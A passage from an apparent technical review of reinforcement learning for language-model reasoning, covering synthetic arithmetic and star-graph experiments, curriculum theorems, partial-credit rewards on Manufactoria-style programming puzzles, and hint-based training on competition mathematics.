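The Bansal team knew the mixture of their pre-training data, but not which texts had taught the model to solve a given problem. Zhang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by generating problems with a program. It builds a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, then turns the network into a word problem about animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals. One problem asks how many public high schools a city has. To answer it, the model has to work out the numbers of several other schools and then solve 2x + 18 = 22.

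The number of operations in the network measures how long a solution has to be. The team trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations and their step-by-step solutions. They counted an answer as right only if the result and every required step were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@k.

After pre-training, the models reached nearly 100% pass@128 on problems with up to 10 operations. They solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges.

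| Problems used in RL | Reward during RL | Pass@128 on problems with more than 10 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 operations | levelled off | no clear gain |
| 9–12 operations | rose | improved |
| 11–14 operations | rose | improved at both 11–14 and 15–20 operations |
| 17–20 operations | levelled off | no clear gain |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. But on problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 and not pass@128, whichever range of problems it used. Pass@128 had almost no room to rise, so the result could only have looked like sharpening. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why studies of well-covered subjects and studies of unfamiliar puzzles have reached opposite conclusions about RL.

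They call the productive range the edge of competence. It contains problems that a model usually gets wrong in one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. Researchers can find this range before RL begins by sampling the model's attempts. The team recommends measuring it again during training because it moves as the model improves.

RL failed on problems with 17 to 20 operations because correct answers were too rare to learn from. The team's compute estimates assume six rollouts per problem, or about 1.2 million answers for 200,000 problems. If the model solved problems this long once in 100,000 attempts, the whole run would contain about 12 correct answers. Problems with 7 to 10 operations were too easy, and training on them mostly made the model more reliable at lengths it already knew.

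The most important result in the table is that RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved the model on problems with 15 to 20. The base model had almost never solved these longer problems, and RL did not include any of them. Practice on slightly shorter problems can therefore raise the chance of a longer solution enough for it to appear. It helps that the longer problems use the same four types of operation and differ only in how many operations the model has to chain together.

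In another experiment, the team always ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations but varied the share of harder problems, those near 10 operations, in the pre-training data. RL helped most when that share was about 20%, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When pre-training included almost none of these harder problems, the reward rose little during RL. When it included more than 20%, the base model was better before RL, and RL improved it less.

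### One percent of a new setting

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether RL can carry a skill over to a setting the model has rarely seen. They pre-trained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pre-training data and appeared only in their simplest form, with two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with 2 to 20 operations.

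When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to teach the model to solve them, and the reward did not improve. With 1%, RL succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, ten times as many as in any school problem from pre-training. Pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had learned long solutions from zoo problems and the basic vocabulary of school problems from short examples, and RL taught it to combine the two.

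Further experiments show that 1% is not a general threshold.

| School problems in pre-training | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, two operations | 50% | RL failed |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations | 0% or 1% | little improvement |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | substantial improvement |

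In the last row, a tenth of the supposed minimum was enough, and RL did not need school problems, because pre-training had included school problems of every length. The model had therefore seen complete long solutions in that setting. Two-operation problems were useful only when they were ten times as common and RL also included school problems. The content of the examples thus matters at least as much as their number.

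The percentages can also make the exposure sound smaller than it was. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, and even the 0.1% that failed was 10 million. The team tested no value between the two, so the change from failure to success could lie anywhere in that range. The setting was also new only in its wording, since the problems about schools and zoos used the same arithmetic. A branch of mathematics with its own rules would be harder for the model than new nouns are.

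### Mid-training and RL on the same budget

OctoThinker showed that mid-training can prepare Llama for RL, but it used so much additional data that the comparison with RL alone was unequal. Zhang and colleagues started with models pre-trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then compared mid-training by next-token prediction, RL, and one followed by the other, using the same total compute for each. Most of the problems in both stages had 11 to 14 operations, with a smaller share of easier ones to keep the model from forgetting how to solve them.

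To compare costs, they counted passes through the network. Ordinary training costs about 6 units of computation per parameter and token, 2 to predict and 4 to compute the update. RL needs the same 6, plus 2 to generate the answer and 2 to run the reference copy for the KL penalty. Each token in RL therefore costs 10/6, or 5/3, as much. One hundred RL steps with 1,024 problems each, six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer cost as much as mid-training on

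5/3 × 102,400 × 6 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 billion tokens.

On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the budget went to mid-training and 20% to RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was highest when 20% went to mid-training and 80% to RL. In the main comparison on these longest problems, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points.

However, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems when budgets were equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more. A short period of mid-training seems to help most when there is too little compute for RL to find many solutions on its own. Like SFT, mid-training also had the advantage of worked solutions to copy, so even with equal compute it would not be an option where nobody has written them.

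### Two measures of exposure

Both studies found that RL can begin long before a model is competent if pre-training has covered the right material. In both, RL did less when the problems were too far beyond the base model, and raised pass@k at larger k when the model had room to improve. Both also found that a modest amount of well-chosen data could make RL much more effective.

Their figures of 4 billion tokens and 1% measure different things and cannot be converted into each other. Bansal and colleagues varied how long the model trained on a fixed mixture and measured how often it produced complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and varied how often one kind of simple problem appeared. Their 1% was enough only because much of the remaining 99% taught the model how to chain operations together. Neither figure shows how much mathematics a web corpus needs,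 since one model's data were 20% mathematics and the other's were all arithmetic problems.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes full-solution support from primitive coverage. Full-solution support is how readily a model produces complete, correct solutions within a realistic number of samples, which pass@k roughly estimates. Primitive coverage is whether the model can carry out each step of a solution when the steps are already arranged for it. The short school problems taught the model primitives, and the long zoo problems had already taught it to combine them, so it could produce complete solutions to long school problems during RL.

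RL can also fail to improve a model that can already perform every operation a task requires. Qu trained three small language models on synthetic tasks that required combining simple operations. Some checkpoints performed each operation reliably on its own but never sampled a complete solution during RL, and RL did not improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, complete solutions began to appear, and RL then produced large gains.

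## Graph search: zero reward, and the effect of easier problems

Qu got RL started by first training the model on worked combinations of simple operations. When no worked solutions are available, the model needs another way to reach its first success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) compared several ways to do this on a puzzle that their model never solved at the start. Plain RL and three methods designed for scarce rewards all failed, but plain RL succeeded once the training set also included easier versions of the puzzle.

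### A star with ten branches

The puzzle comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). A star graph has a centre with several separate branches running outward. The prompt lists the graph's edges and gives the centre as the start and the tip of one branch as the destination. The model has to write the path between them. One small example has these edges:

81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81, 124–199

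The start is 97 and the destination is 252. Three edges touch 97, so there are three branches: 97–124–199, 97–285–182 and 97–81–252. The answer is 97, 81, 252.

Working backward is easiest because there is never a choice to make: 252 appears in only one edge, with 81, and the other edge of 81 leads to 97. A model can also work forward, following one branch to its tip and returning to the centre if the tip is wrong. Writing the path without searching first is harder, because the first step out of the centre depends on what is at the far end. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), next-token prediction fails to teach transformers to do this even with plenty of data, although they can learn it from an objective that covers several tokens at once. With a chain of thought, a model can search the graph before it answers.

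The hard version has ten branches, each ten nodes long, counting the centre as in the example, so the prompt lists 90 edges. Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these graphs, and the model never produced a correct answer.

A model that picked a branch at random and copied it out correctly would be right 10% of the time, so choosing the wrong branch does not fully explain the failure. The model probably also could not follow a long branch through the list without mistakes. If it picked a branch at random and got each of the remaining eight steps right 60% of the time, it would succeed about once in 600 attempts.

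The sampling settings made rare successes even rarer. The team used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up at most 0.1% of the probability at each step. The model could never sample an excluded token, so it may have been unable to produce some correct answers.

### Why all four methods failed

The plain algorithm was Dr. GRPO, with five rollouts per graph. Every rollout failed, so every advantage was zero.

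VinePPO tries to find out which steps of an answer helped. It divides the answer into steps and has the model finish the answer several times from each dividing point, three times in these runs. The share of completions that succeed is an estimate V of the chance of success from that point, and the advantage of a step is

V(after the step) − V(before the step).

If one of three completions succeeds before a step and two succeed after it, the step gets an advantage of +1/3. On the hard graphs, no completion succeeded, so every step got an advantage of 0.

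The progress-rewards method computes the same difference, but a separate model, called the prover, finishes the answers. Training adds five times this difference to the ordinary advantage. The standard prover is the starting model with four tries at each completion. It never succeeded either, so these step rewards were also zero.

Best-of-N-aware training rewards a model for getting at least one of N answers right, in the hope that its answers will become more varied. Here N was 8. If p is the chance that an answer fails, the method gives right and wrong answers the weights

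N p^(N−1) / (1 − p^N) and N (1 − p^(N−1)) / (1 − p^N).

As p approaches 1, the weight on a correct answer grows without limit, so even one would have had a large effect, but the model produced none. The updates could only make the answers it had just written less likely.

Prakash and Buvanesh studied this failure on graphs with five branches of length five, which Dr. GRPO can solve. With a weak KL penalty, the model's answers quickly grew longer and turned into repeated characters. A penalty that started strong and then weakened kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. They blame very large weights on wrong answers when p is close to 1. But by the formula, that weight is always between 7 and 8 for N = 8, and they also capped it at 3. The lack of right answers to balance the wrong ones may matter more than the size of the weight.

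With the same code, all four methods learned to solve graphs with three branches of length three, and VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO. The base model already solved about 20% of these graphs, so about two thirds of groups of five would contain both a success and a failure. On the hard graphs, each iteration of VinePPO and progress rewards was about five times slower than for the other two methods, so the team ran them about five times as long, but still saw no success. Judging individual steps can speed up learning, but only if some completions succeed.

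### Step rewards from a stronger model

A better helper should solve this problem, since progress rewards do not require the model in training to succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two. One, trained only on graphs with five branches of length five, solved about 65% of the hard graphs. The other, trained on a mixture of those graphs and the hard ones, solved about 85%.

With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of step advantages became nonzero. Training still failed, and the model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

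The team thinks the helpers were too different from the model they were guiding. A helper that can search is often able to finish a half-written answer that the weaker model cannot. The reward then makes the weaker model more likely to write that beginning, but the model still cannot finish the answer.

A strong helper can also succeed after a bad beginning, which makes good and bad steps hard to tell apart. Each helper had four tries per completion. If the tries were independent and all graphs equally hard, a model that solves 65% of graphs in one try would solve 98.5% in four.

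Chance may have produced many of the non-zero advantages. If a step leaves the chance of success unchanged at 65%, two estimates based on three completions each will still differ 67% of the time. A non-zero advantage for half the steps is therefore weak evidence that the rewards identified useful steps. Training needs rewards that favour steps the model itself can build on, and rewards can vary widely without favouring those steps.

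### Which easier graphs help

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data. In one run, half the graphs were hard and half had five branches of length five. The model learned to solve both kinds.

The weaker helper had never trained on a hard graph, yet it solved about 65% of them. This suggests that practice on the smaller graphs can carry over to the large ones and produce the successes that ordinary RL needs to start learning from them. Including hard graphs in training raised accuracy to about 85%.

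Other easy graphs did not help.

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones, in equal shares | What happened | Hard graphs solved? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | both kinds learned | yes |
| 2 branches of length 5 | the model often tried only two branches, then answered | no |
| 5 branches of length 2 | the model looked up a single edge | no |
| All three kinds | all four kinds learned | yes |

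In both failed runs, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data but not the hard half. With branches of length two, the destination is next to the centre, so the answer is just the start and the destination. Both are in the prompt, so the model never has to follow a branch or turn back.

Two-branch graphs require some searching, but they reward a model that stops after two branches. This habit doesn't fully explain the failure, because a model that accurately searched two of ten branches would still find the destination in a fifth of the hard graphs, which is enough for RL to start. The model probably also made errors following branches twice as long as those it had trained on.

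The reward approached 1 in the run with all three kinds of easier graph. The unhelpful graphs used some of the training time but did not stop the model from learning. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every easier version available, since it is hard to know in advance which one the model will learn the right method from.

They suggest that easier problems teach whole sequences of actions, such as following a branch to its tip and then returning to the centre. A model can then search by combining these sequences, which is much easier than finding a correct answer token by token.

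All these experiments used one model and one kind of puzzle. In a post about the work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) add that SFT on a stronger model's successful solutions also helped on this task. They excluded this approach from the comparison because they wanted to test methods that do not need such solutions.

### Two chains and a proof

Ran-Milo and colleagues used a similar task to prove that RL can depend on easy problems. A program randomly divides 2n numbered points into two chains of n points each. The model receives all the links and a starting point, then writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if this is the end of the chain it started on and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives an average reward of 0.5.

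Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in one step for chains of every length, but a single-layer transformer can solve it by writing out the chain link by link. The reward does not favour this short route, so the model can also earn nearly full reward very inefficiently, by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end.

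The theorems concern a single-layer transformer with simplified attention. They assume that, at the start of training, the model is more likely to step forward than backward by some fixed margin and has some fixed chance of jumping to the other chain. Training follows the exact average gradient, so unlucky sampling does not affect the results.

Suppose a share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, and the rest start far away. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that after a time of order

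n² / (c ε²),

the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, even on problems harder than any in training. Halving the share of easy problems at most doubles this time bound. The proof does not allow problems of intermediate difficulty, but the team's experiments worked with them too.

If every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of n away from the end, the total change in the model's output probabilities stays below ε until time ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant. The waiting time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chains.

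A simplified calculation explains both results. Suppose that at each step the model jumps to a random place with probability 20% and otherwise moves forward. After a jump, its position no longer depends on which chain it started on, so it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it avoids jumping, it finishes at the right one. The average reward is therefore

(chance of no jump) + ½ × (chance of at least one jump).

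From three steps away, the chance of no jump is 0.8³, or 51%, and the average reward is 75.6%. From fifty steps away, the chance of no jump is about one in 70,000 and the average reward is 50.0007%. If the model improves slightly, so that it jumps 19% of the time instead of 20%, the average reward rises by about one percentage point on the three-step problem but by only 0.0006 points on the fifty-step problem. A small improvement therefore has a noticeable effect on the reward only near the end of a chain.

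Easy problems help with hard ones because this model uses the same rule at every point. When it learns to step forward near the end of a chain, it learns to do so everywhere. Jumps become rarer, and problems that start far from the end begin to contribute to learning too.

The failure in this theorem differs from the one on star graphs. The model is rewarded half the time, but the rewards hardly depend on how well it follows the chain.

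The team also trained small transformers without most of the simplifying assumptions, using sampled answers. One model was trained on chains of 12 points, only on problems at most four steps from the end. It solved every test problem, including those that needed up to 11 steps, by moving straight along the chain.

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a similar advantage for another task. Training on gradually deeper problems, or with gradually shorter hints, reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that the model in this setting effectively receives feedback for partial progress, whereas their model learns only from final answers.

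### Easy and hard equations for language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem has 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and a shuffled list of equations such as x₁₂ = (x₂ + x₁₅ + 1) mod 2. The model has to find the value of one variable. Difficulty is the length of the longest chain of equations leading to that variable, and the hardest problems have chains of 14. They trained both models with GRPO for 800 steps.

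| Problems used in RL | Qwen on the hardest problems | Llama on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only (Hard-15) | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Full range of difficulty (Mixed-15) | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Easier part of the range only (Mixed-10) | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The answer is always 0 or 1, so random guessing would score about 50%. On a test of 1,000 problems, a score of 52.9% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Training on the hardest problems alone therefore taught the models little or nothing that the test could detect.

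When half of all answers are right by luck, 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO therefore had plenty of non-zero advantages, so all-fail groups were not the cause. These advantages mostly reflected lucky guesses, as the theory describes.

A second experiment gave a less extreme result. The team reused Zhang and colleagues' small model, pre-trained on arithmetic problems with up to 10 operations, and tested it on 20-operation problems. The model solved 43.15% of the test problems after RL on 20-operation problems alone (Hard-20), 84.77% after RL on problems with 10 to 20 operations (Mixed-20), and 78.68% after RL on problems with 10 to 17 operations.

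These figures are pass@128, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt scores for Qwen and Llama. The 43.15% is 85 of 197 problems. Some of these successes may have been possible before RL, and some may have been lucky guesses, since the test did not check the working. Still, training on hard problems alone does not always leave a model with nothing to learn from. The theorem predicts an impractically long wait only as chains become long, and this model could already solve problems half as long as the test problems.

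Having some easier problems in the training set mattered more than simply having several difficulty levels. To separate the two effects, the team compared training sets with the same number of levels and the same share of the hardest problems. On the equations, levels 5, 10 and 15 led to 96.8% accuracy, while levels 13, 14 and 15 led to 52.9%. On the arithmetic, levels 10, 13, 17 and 20 led to 80.2%, and levels 17 to 20 led to 48.2%.

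Problems can also be too easy. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that training only on very simple examples did not produce success on the hardest ones. Similarly, on the star graphs, the model easily learned lookups and two-branch searches, but these did not prepare it for the full task.

### Plateaus between difficulty levels

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses training sets that contain both easy and hard problems but leave too large a gap in difficulty between them. A simplified transformer has to apply L operations in order. It can already perform each operation, so RL only has to teach it to pick the right one at each step.

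Let Δ be the probability of the correct next result minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. The team shows that, apart from lucky guesses, the average reward is about Δ^L, and the main part of the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

For long problems, Δ^L is tiny until Δ is close to 1. As the model masters a problem, 1 − Δ approaches zero and the gradient shrinks. The table shows Δ^L for three lengths, using the same Δ for each. In the full analysis, longer problems have a lower Δ because the model must choose among more operations.

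| Δ | 5 operations | 15 operations | 45 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 0.05% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

By the time the model earns 59% on problems with 5 operations, it earns 21% on those with 15. It can then learn from the 15-operation problems while still learning from the shorter ones, and this later prepares it for those with 45. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model moves from easy to hard problems although the training set never changes. Without the middle level, the 5-operation problems have to bring Δ close to 1 by themselves while their gradient shrinks.

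The theorems describe how long the model waits between levels. A wait begins when the reward at one level reaches 99% and ends when the reward at the next level reaches 1%. Let R be the ratio between neighbouring lengths, d the number of possible states and C a constant that depends on the pre-trained part of the network. When the gaps are very large, meaning that R grows with d, the wait is proportional to d^(C−1), leaving aside factors that both cases share. When R is a fixed number of at least 2, the wait is at most proportional to

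d^(CR/(C+R) − 1).

For example, if C is 10 and R is 2, the exponent falls from 9 to about 0.67. In both cases, the model masters the next level quickly once the reward there becomes detectable. Large gaps therefore produce long flat stretches followed by sudden jumps, a pattern called grokking.

In a small experiment with problems of 5, 15 and 45 operations, progress on each length carried over to the next. When the only lengths were 5 and 35, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

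Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on multiplication, rewarding only the exact product. Accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps when they trained it only on 3- or 4-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when they trained it only on 5-digit numbers.

The next experiments mixed problems of different lengths. With every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model began to improve on each length soon after the previous one, and it eventually solved some 9-digit problems. With only 3, 6 and 9 digits, learning plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on 9-digit problems stayed at zero. The first mixture had more lengths as well as smaller gaps between them, but the longest problems had 9 digits in both.

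Qwen3-4B-Base showed the same pattern with two mixtures of multiplication problems, one with 4, 6 and 10 digits and the other with 4, 10 and 18 digits. This comparison is less convincing because 18-digit multiplication is much harder than 10-digit multiplication, whatever else is in the mixture.

A flat reward on hard problems can therefore mean either that more training will end the plateau or that the plateau is too long for any practical run. The reward curve looks the same in both cases. Adding problems of intermediate difficulty is more promising than waiting.

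The theory covers only one kind of difficulty, the number of steps. Huang and colleagues note that hard problems in practice may also require rarer skills or belong to unfamiliar subjects. More training on short problems might not help with those.

### When easy problems get in the way

In ordinary mathematics, adding easier problems has sometimes made results worse. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. After enough RL on these problems alone, the model could solve about 6% of them.

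The team then trained on 256 hard problems and 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The pass@32 score on the hard problems rose faster at first, but levelled off below the score from training on hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones the model solved about 60% of the time, it solved even fewer hard ones.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference. During RL, the model learns fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, and it uses the same weights for every problem. Updates that perfect its answers to easy problems can therefore make its rare correct answers to hard problems even less likely.

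They examined the effect with just one easy and one hard problem. When the two were unrelated, the model took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on that problem alone. A closely related easy problem was better, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it sped up learning slightly or slowed it down. They also tried rewarding pass@k directly, which is similar to best-of-N-aware training, and the model solved fewer hard problems as k increased.

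The conflict with the star-graph results is probably smaller than it looks. One method solves star graphs of every size, so practice on small graphs helps with large ones, whereas an easy mathematics problem may have little in common with a hard one. Training on the hard mathematics problems alone also produced an occasional success, so adding easy problems could interfere with that progress, while training on the hard star graphs alone made no progress to interfere with.

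Programming results also suggest that mixing difficulty levels is not always best. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B Base on easy, medium and hard questions separately. Training on easy questions brought quick gains, possibly from overfitting to simple kinds of problem, while training on hard ones brought slow progress because rewards were rare. In other runs, mixing the levels could cause tasks to interfere with one another.

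Developers who add easier problems therefore need ones that use the same method as the hard problems and lead up to them in small enough steps. A program can generate such a series for star graphs or multiplication, but for many problems no such series is available. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulates the hard problems into easier versions, then adjusts which versions the model sees as it improves. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% in earlier work using other methods. The earlier figures come from separate studies, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

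## Problems that no sample solves: partial credit and hints

When no suitable series of easier problems exists, developers can keep the hard problems and change how they mark or present them. They can give a program partial credit for passing some of its tests, so its score can rise before it is fully correct. The final answer to a mathematics problem is usually either right or wrong, but a model may be able to finish a solution that someone else has started. Researchers have used both methods to get first successes on problems where every sampled answer had failed.

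### Robots and coloured tape

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots. The puzzles are part of DELTA, the team's benchmark of synthetic programming problems. Each robot carries a tape, a string of colours such as BRRB (B for blue, R for red). The player builds a factory from two kinds of part. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot to a next stop that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that has nowhere to go or circles forever.

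The team replaced the game's drawings with a new text language and wrote new families of puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's pre-training data. In the HAS family, the factory must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given string. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

One of its printed attempts, at a factory that should accept tapes containing BRRR, shows what went wrong. The model planned a machine that tracks how much of BRRR it has matched, which is the right idea. But its factory stops searching at the first mismatch, so it rejects RBRRR, which contains the string. The code also lacks the keywords that specify each node's type. After RL, the model implemented the same plan correctly. Its new factory keeps searching after a mismatch, and if the unexpected colour is B, it treats that B as the possible start of a new match.

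### Partial credit first, then all or nothing

Plain GRPO made no progress on HAS. Each step sampled 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and none did.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. The score rose but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from this checkpoint. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of problems.

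The reward curve looked flat during those 450 steps, but the model was probably already learning. With 768 programs per step, a success rate of one in 10,000 produces about one success every 13 steps, and a rate of one in 1,000 produces about three every four steps. GRPO weights these rare successes heavily. Each one makes the next more likely, so progress speeds up, as in the toy model where a small success probability p grows at the rate p².

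The team calls this grokking. The word originally described models that memorize their training data and only much later start to generalize. Here the model rarely solved even the training puzzles before the jump, so the delay probably comes more from scarce rewards than from memorization.

GRPO's formula suggests why partial credit stopped helping. Partial credit can move a model toward nearly correct programs, but it then keeps rewarding them. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, eight pass half of the tests, seven pass 90% and one passes them all. Under partial credit, the perfect program gets an advantage of +1.4 and each near miss gets +0.9, so the seven near misses have a combined advantage more than four times that of the perfect program. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the perfect program gets +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26.

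Nemotron-14B, a model from another family, showed the same long wait and sudden rise when the team trained it on HAS. A warm-up of 100 steps also helped on REGEX, a family of problems that Qwen could already solve occasionally. Without the warm-up, training was slow and performance sometimes fell.

### Shortening the wait

The team tried to make the jump happen earlier with experience replay, which stores successful answers and adds up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle comes up again. This worked, but the model then improved more slowly than without replay, probably because the stored answers came from older versions of the model. Replay also needs at least one success to store, so it could not have replaced the warm-up.

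Adding feedback to replay also made the jump happen earlier. When a program failed, the team gave the model the failed tests and let it continue writing. But training became less stable, and the model often kept its original wrong solution despite this feedback.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some of them worked. After some basic puzzles, one run used REGEX puzzles, where the tape must match a pattern, and another used COMPR puzzles, where the factory reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. Although the two families are about equally hard, the run with REGEX went on to master HAS, while the run with COMPR stayed at a low success rate. REGEX and HAS both involve looking for patterns in a string, so the outcome agrees with the star-graph result that easier problems help when they use the same method as the hard ones.

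### When partial credit is enough

The step rewards that failed on star graphs were also a kind of partial credit, but they depended on whether some model could finish a half-written answer. Manufactoria's tests don't require a successful completion. They check the program the model wrote, and a better program tends to pass more of them.

Partial credit failed on another Manufactoria family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put a string such as BR at the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed them all. Painters can only add colours at the end, so one solution is to paint a marker and then BR, and move the original colours from the front to the back one at a time until the marker reaches the front. A program that just paints BR at the end gets an empty tape and a few others right, but is no closer to this solution. Such lucky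 passes could explain why the share rose and then levelled off. A partial score helps only if the changes that raise it also lead toward a full solution.

### New ability or new combination?

By the usual test, HAS clearly counts as expansion, since the model went from no successes in 128 attempts per puzzle to solving every puzzle. Sun and colleagues present it as evidence that RL can discover strategies a model could not carry out before.

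The printed answers support a narrower reading. Before RL, the model already proposed to track partial matches, a standard method for finding one string inside another, and the prompt explained the rules of the language, but the model could not combine the two without mistakes. RL therefore seems to have built a working procedure from familiar parts, much as it built shortcuts in the artificial grammar of Abdulsalam and colleagues. But two printed answers are weak evidence, and the model may have lacked something else on other puzzles.

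A different DELTA task tested how far new skills carry over. The model had to write a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. Qwen could already solve a few of the basic versions, so training used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The model then solved 50–75% of somewhat harder problems, but under 10% of the hardest ones tested. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as a moving box with gravity, compared with almost none before RL.

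The model still solved almost none of the scenes arranged so that the ball repeats exactly the same path. Sun and colleagues included these scenes to test whether the model could find a qualitatively different strategy. An accurate general simulator would handle them too, so the failure suggests the model had learned to write programs suited to the kinds of scene it trained on.

### Showing part of a solution

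Competition mathematics problems rarely come with anything like a set of tests. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave the model part of a worked solution instead. They sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 2,000 competition problems, and the model never solved 147 of the problems, about 7%.

Ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems helped with some of these 147. By step 400, the model solved about 24% of them at least once in eight attempts, but it improved little in the remaining 800 steps. The researchers then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a step-by-step solution to each of the 147. They put the first part of that solution in the prompt and asked the original Qwen model to write a complete answer.

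| Share of the teacher's solution shown | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

The 2.2% in the first row shows that some of the "unsolvable" problems were only very hard for the model. Even the full solution did not always help, partly because the teacher got 11 of the problems wrong.

With a quarter of the solution in the prompt, a third of the problems can already give GRPO something to learn from. The remaining task is to withdraw the help. Zhu and Han do this separately for each problem:

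1. Set the problem's limit to the full number of steps in the teacher's solution.
2. At each visit, show a random number of steps between zero and the limit.
3. Sample eight answers and apply the usual GRPO update.
4. If at least half of the answers are right, lower the limit to the number of steps just shown. Otherwise leave it alone.

For a ten-step solution, the chance of practising with no help starts at 1 in 11. After a success with four steps shown, it rises to 1 in 5. The limit on shown steps never goes back up, because a failure is weak evidence about a model that is still improving. AdaBack, an earlier method from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, increases the help after a failure and tends to settle at a level where the model still gets some help. By the end of training, about 60% of practice used no help under the new rule, compared with 40% under AdaBack.

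| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Problems used | Average of nine tests | Pass@256 on AIME 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| GRPO without help | 2,000 | 44.3% | 60.0% |
| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Zhu and Han's rule | 128 | 47.3% | 70.0% |

All 128 problems came from the 147. The ten-point gap in pass@256 is nine of the 90 AIME problems, so the new rule let the model solve more problems within 256 attempts. SFT on the teacher's solutions to the same 128 problems raised the nine-test average by only 3 points, compared with 10.5 for the new rule, so the gain did not come simply from copying the teacher.

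Zhu and Han stress that they needed only a sixteenth as many problems as ordinary GRPO, but the smaller set saved no training computation. All the RL runs had 1,200 steps, so the model worked on each of the 128 problems about 1,200 times. Ordinary GRPO also had no access to the teacher, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing unsolved problems and how much from the teacher's help.

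### Practising with a hint, tested without one

A model that practises with hints may learn only to use the hints. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model can answer a problem in two ways. A shortcut always works with the hint and never works without it, while a robust method works 30% of the time either way. Training with the hint favours the shortcut, even though it will fail on the test, where there is no hint.

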